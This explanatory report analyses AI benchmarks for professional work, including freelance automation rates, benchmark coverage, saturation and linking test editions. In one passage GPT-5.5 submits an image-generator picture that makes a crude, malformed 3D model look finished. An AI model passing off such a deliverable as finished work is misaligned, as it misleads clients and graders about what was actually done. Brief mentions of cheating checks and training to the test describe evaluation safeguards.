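Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized its work the way a demanding client would. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other new models up to $50. A designer who types one request into a chat window would probably see a lower success rate.

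The average project is worth $600. If an agent spends $150 on every project and 15.8% of the results are acceptable (its automation rate), each acceptable result costs about $950, so hiring the freelancer is cheaper. At a rate of 41.3% and the same spending, each costs about $360. Actual spending is probably lower, because most projects didn't reach the $150 limit, but checking which results are acceptable adds to the cost.

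That last job is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. For newer models, the judge's automation rates were two to three times too high, although it ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the actual model was crude and malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

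In October 2025, the best models did work at least as good as a professional's on 47.6% of GDPval tasks but only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, although both benchmarks used paid work. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects tend to be longer, but length doesn't explain the difference very well, because agents did no worse on the projects that took people longer. The kind of work probably matters more, since many of the freelance projects need design, video or 3D software. An accounting firm would therefore have been too pessimistic about the models if it had judged them by the freelance projects, and GDPval would have made an animation studio far too optimistic.

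A model can also lead the rankings and still fall short of what an employer needs. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on work from its own office. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its index of general capabilities. (This is not the Hong who worked on the Korean licensing benchmark.)

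### Why so many benchmarks are about programming

GDPval is unusual in trying to cover many kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. GPT-5 matched each task in a sample to job families and work activities in O*NET. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with about nine in ten.

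Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, and contain very little interaction with other people. (Wang and colleagues say that these two activities together account for less than 5% of employment, but the 3.1% and 2.4% they give for them add up to 5.5%.)

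A benchmark can have many tasks and still cover few kinds of work. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks, which cover 9% of the job families. The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks that cover 48%, and no other benchmark in the study covers more.

Wang and colleagues say benchmarks favor programming because it is convenient to test. A developer can state a programming task in a few sentences and check the answer automatically by running the code. A management task, such as reorganizing a department that keeps missing its deadlines, needs pages of background, and experts may disagree about whether the plan was good. A developer who needs thousands of tasks with reliable scores will therefore choose programming.

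This explanation fits both the pattern and what the review of 445 benchmarks found about reused datasets. But Wang and colleagues did not ask benchmark makers for their reasons. Developers may also test programming because they sell coding tools or because, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent that can write software can use it for many other kinds of work.

Buyers have their own reasons to make do with existing benchmarks. Hudson (2026) explains in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* that before a bank can test a model internally, it has to vet the supplier and assess the security risks, which is hard to do for every new release. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, therefore sorted 452 public benchmarks by work activity so that banks and similar institutions could use published results for a first comparison of models. None covered managerial activities.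 Wang and colleagues found a few management tasks because they sorted by job family, and a manager's job can include tasks that don't involve managing people.

### Whether professional content predicts better

Uneven coverage matters because a model that is better at one kind of work is not always better at another. Strong models do tend to do well on many tests, but a law firm can't simply pick the one with the best programming score. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives an example from August 2026 in which two models had similar general scores but differed clearly on office tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 61 and 60 points on an index that combines many tests. On a version of GDPval that compares models' office work directly, Opus 5 led by more than 100 points on a chess-style scale, which means that it would win about 64% of comparisons. The GDPval result would therefore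 have been more useful than the index to someone choosing a model for office work.

This evidence comes from one pair of models, and the office tasks are themselves a benchmark. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a benchmark that takes its content from a professional standard predicts usefulness better than one that doesn't. The best indirect evidence is the comparison with hospital records. If a model that answers correctly about a disease is more likely to succeed with patients who have it, a test that leaves out common diseases will miss failures that matter.

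The strongest evidence against relying on the claim also comes from medicine. Models that passed licensing exams still failed to help the public, even though the exams follow a professional standard and their outlines are based on what practitioners do. So besides covering professional content, a test has to resemble the job in other ways, including how messy the information is, whether the model has to produce finished work, and who will use the answer.

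A test without professional content might also predict how useful a model is in a profession, but somebody would have to establish the link with a trial and repeat the trial when new kinds of models came out. Hardly any benchmark comes with such a trial, so in practice a benchmark for a profession needs professional content.

The ministry could run the missing comparison itself. It has two tests, one based on its blueprint and one from the contractor that mostly covers widely documented subjects. It could score a set of models on both, have teachers use the models, and see which score better predicts the time saved. Finding enough models would be difficult. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95, so the ministry probably couldn't tell which test was better.

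Checking item by item needs only one model. The ministry could collect 400 real requests from teachers, match each to a row of the blueprint, and have experienced teachers judge model A's replies. On the test, A got 45% of the rarely documented items right. If it handles about 45% of real requests on those subjects properly, the score is a good guide to that part of the job. If it handles only 20%, the teachers' messages should help explain why. For example, teachers may have left out the pupil's age or sent a photograph where the test had typed text.

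## How quickly a benchmark stops being informative

If the ministry's test turns out to be a good guide to how a model handles real requests, the ministry will want to use it on next year's models too. The test could stop being informative in three ways.

The best models may all score so close to a benchmark's maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that six leading models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about seven questions.

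A benchmark may become less informative because its items leak or developers start training for them. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but 39% on a new version that OpenAI built using flaws from the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the decline may come from flaws that are harder to exploit or from stricter scoring.

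A benchmark may also become less informative because the profession stops using the knowledge it tests. Suppose a reform changes the correct answers to 50 of the ministry's items on assessment rules. Until someone corrects the answer key, a fully up-to-date model can score at most 95%, while a model that still follows the old rules is marked correct on those 50 items.

Writing new items addresses leaks of old ones into training data but doesn't make the benchmark harder. ArXivMath takes new problems every month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 solved 91% of the June 2026 problems without tools, though the model may have seen some of the abstracts in training.

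### How each kind of content ages

Suppose a newer model D gets everything right that model A did. D scores 96% on widely documented content, up from A's 90%, and 75% on rarely documented content, up from A's 45%.

| Test | Model A | Model D | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's 1,000 items | 63% | 83% | 20 points |
| The contractor's test | 83% | 93% | 10 points |
| The 370 items that A failed | 0% | 55% | 55 points |

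Scores on the contractor's test can rise by only 7 more points, although D still fails a quarter of the rarely documented items. Tests whose content follows the training data will therefore tend to reach their maximum scores first.

The score on the 370 failed items starts lowest but climbs fastest. D gets 204 items right that A got wrong. These make up 20% of the ministry's test and 55% of the filtered one, so the filtered test makes the same progress look 2.7 times as large. The filtered test contains only items that A got wrong, which ties it to A's generation of models. A much later model may pass all 370 items and still make mistakes on material that A never got wrong.

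Developers can also use published failures to decide what to repair. They can train for any public test, but every item on a list of failures is a known fault. If they repair only cases close to the published ones, the score goes up but the models perform about the same in practice.

Such a test may already be too easy for newer models by the time it is published. When Kelly and colleagues released Humanity's First Exam, the five best models already scored nearly full marks on single attempts.

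Changes in the profession most affect a test based on a professional standard. In the ministry's blueprint, 450 items depend on the national curriculum, assessment rules or special-needs law, all of which the government can change. The contractor's test has at most 150 such items, and the correct answers to its questions on fractions will be the same in ten years.

### Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 61%

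The exam came out in early 2025. The table lists results with and without tools separately, because web search and the ability to run code make it a different test.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

The first two figures come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Anthropic (2026) reported 53.0% for Opus 4.6 in February, after a better check for cheating found three more cases and lowered the score by 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI reported the score for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported those for the two Fable models in September. For the runs with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check for copied answers.

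Differences of a point or two on Humanity's Last Exam mean little. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives Fable 5 a score of 55.5%, about two points below Anthropic's figure. The leaderboard leaves out the questions with images, which may explain the difference.

Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam and was not used in the filtering, still scored only 7.8%, so the filter alone does not explain the exam's low early scores. Later models did get much better at these questions, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from training for the exam. The makers list later models separately because developers could by then see the questions.

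A score of 61% also leaves less room for improvement on the exam than it appears to, because if about 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%.

Professional content doesn't seem to slow the rise in scores. The score without tools rose by 36 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.1. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects come from paid freelance work, rose by 39 points in about the same time. The two scales aren't really comparable, but these figures give no reason to think the freelance projects will stay informative longer.

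### What Artificial Analysis replaced

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68%.

Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond, nearly the same as its score without tools on the original HLE. Removing faulty questions normally raises scores, so the new version is presumably harder in some other way. The reason may be its large share of knowledge questions, since Opus 5.5 got 58% of those right, compared with 78% of the reasoning questions.

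The exam left the index after about 21 months, before models had reached its ceiling, and its successor is a selection of the same questions, which were chosen because models failed them. These questions still separate the best models from each other, which counts against the claim that such content "quickly becomes obsolete". The old scores did become outdated quickly, since a buyer could learn nothing from an 8% score about the models on sale a year and a half later.

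The same revision removed GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, the set of tasks from 44 occupations. Professional content evidently doesn't guarantee a test a permanent place. But Artificial Analysis gave no reason for the removal in the announcement, and it still runs GDPval-AA as an additional evaluation. It has moved the original Humanity's Last Exam to a list of legacy tests.

GDPval-AA also still separated models. In Anthropic's September table, Fable 5.1 was rated 1,853, Claude Opus 5 1,824 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,711. On a chess-style scale, Fable 5.1 would win about 54% of comparisons with Opus 5 and 69% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three other tests of office work still make up a quarter of the index.

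Older professional exams are better evidence that benchmarks become less informative as they age. The model o1-preview scored 96% on medical licensing questions from the profession's own exam, which left so little room for higher scores that Zuo and colleagues built a harder test.

### A comparison of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* compares 60 text-only benchmarks, which the researchers found mainly in 61 reports by model developers and in widely cited papers. A team of 23 recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and answer format. To measure saturation, they compared the best score with the fifth-best:

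R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The saturation index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are within the margin of error of one another. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Saturation was no higher among multiple-choice tests than among tests with open answers, and no lower among private tests than among public ones, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests created by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age.

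None of the study's six hypotheses concerns professional content. The closest compares experts with crowd workers, but it doesn't help much here because experts wrote both the Moscow teaching items and Humanity's Last Exam. The study also suggests, based on only a few examples, that continually collecting new questions that fool models may make a benchmark last longer. That counts against the idea that choosing questions because models fail them always shortens a benchmark's life.

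They found that larger tests were less saturated, but their formula partly guarantees this. It calculates the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. The ministry's 1,000 items would count as about 32. If the five best models scored between 86% and 90%, the saturation index would be 0.79 with 1,000 items and 0.47 with 10,000. If all 1,000 items counted in full, the index would be below 0.001, which means almost no saturation.

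The researchers checked this choice by counting every item in full. The order of the benchmarks barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the formula. The comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more reliable.

The study also looks at each benchmark only once, so it can't show how quickly any of them became saturated. It names ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. By the fall of 2026, OpenAI listed five leading models at 97.5% or more on the first version of ARC-AGI.

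### When a full score is good news

A test may stop being useful for ranking models because they now meet the standard, and that is worth knowing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* makes this point about any valid benchmark. If the best models all score 96% on the ministry's test and do as well on fresh items, they meet the ministry's standard. The ministry can then stop using the test to rank them and keep it as an entry requirement for new models.

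A model might also score the same 96% on the contractor's test by getting every widely documented item right and 73% of the others, but it would score 84% on the ministry's test. In their slides on the study, the researchers call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question is settled.

Once models reach a benchmark's ceiling, test makers need to decide what to test next. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for reasoning tests as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that human experts can do within hours, and that those experts still do better than models. It calls this recipe obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of these features.

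A professional standard makes a benchmark fairly easy to update, because much of the work never fitted the recipe. For the ministry's row on special-needs support, the test could replace single questions with writing a support plan from a folder of reports and photographs. The duty would be the same, but the task would be longer and harder to grade. A test built from A's failures has no such description behind it, so updating it would require looking for new failures.

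### The profession's own clock

Professional standards change slowly compared with models. The last two test plans for the American nursing exam took effect in 2023 and 2026. The new bar exam took about seven years, from its organizers' survey of lawyers in 2019 to the first exam in July 2026.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 61% in less than the three years between revisions of the nursing plan. A benchmark maker who follows the plan would therefore have to replace items, and perhaps make them harder, several times before the plan changed.

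The ministry needs to check the facts in the answer keys at least once a year, since parliament can repeal a law at any time. It also needs to review the blueprint, but less often.

### Linking old and new editions

When the ministry replaces 250 of its items, it can use the other 750 to keep scores comparable, as exam boards do with repeated items. It can also rerun the old models on the revised benchmark, whereas exam boards can't bring back last year's candidates.

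Suppose model A got 63% of the 250 old items right and gets 55% of their replacements right. A simple version of the curve that Land and Bikel used turns these percentages into a common scale:

ability − difficulty = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

A's log-odds of a correct answer are 0.53 on the old items and 0.20 on the new ones, so the new items are 0.33 harder. A new model, E, gets 76% of the new items right, which is 1.15 on the same scale. Adding 0.33 gives 1.48, or 81.5% on items as hard as the old ones. If E also gets 82% of the 750 repeated items right, it scores 80.5% on the new edition, equivalent to about 82% on last year's.

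The new items lowered A's score by 8 points but E's by less than 6, so the ministry can't add a fixed number of points to every score. It should also run several old models, since A may do badly on the new items for a reason specific to A. The repeated items also help to detect leaks. If E got 97% of them right but only 76% of the new ones, the gap would be far too large to come from the difference in difficulty.

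Artificial Analysis revised the AA-Omniscience benchmark by removing questions that were public or had become too easy, correcting others and adding new ones. When it compared the two editions, models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new one, with a median drop of 0.6 points.

Removing easy questions can have a larger effect on scores. The index now uses only 40 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% of the 40 right. If it can still solve the other 30, it would score 84% on all 70.

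Without a link between scores on the old and new tests, a change of test can look like a change in the models. Artificial Analysis puts the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at 3 points on the previous version of its index and 12 on version 5. The 12-point gap is to a model that its developer had not yet released for download, and the best models already available for download were 26 points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index at the same time to follow models on one continuous scale.

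Rerunning old models only works while they are available, and developers withdraw commercial ones. Anthropic had a related problem with DRACO, a test of research reports, because the model that originally graded it was no longer available. Changing the grader can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, though the systems' ranking stays the same. The ministry would be safer keeping a few open-weight models on its own computers for reruns, and using open-weight graders kept there too.

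Linking two editions also requires that they cover the same thing. If a new survey leads the ministry to double the items on pupils who speak a regional language, it should report scores under both sets of weights for a year and then start a new series.

### When AI changes the work

The lawyers in the 2019 survey described their work three years before ChatGPT came out. If new lawyers now have models do much of their research and spend that time checking the results, the survey gives too much weight to searching and probably too little to spotting invented cases.

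More frequent surveys would help, but they can also lead a benchmark to neglect work that models have taken over. A practice analysis usually asks people how often they do a task. Suppose models take over writing exercises and explanations, and teachers who used to do this every week now do it about once a year. The task's frequency rating falls from 4 to 1. If the ministry multiplies ratings as before, that row of the blueprint shrinks from 250 items to about 77, even though it covers what the ministry's schools use the models for most.

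A licensing exam for teachers might reasonably make that cut. For a test of assistants, the survey should ask how often the task needs doing, regardless of who does it, and separately who does it now. From the second answer, the ministry would learn which duties schools have already handed over, and where a drop in quality would reach pupils before a teacher saw it.
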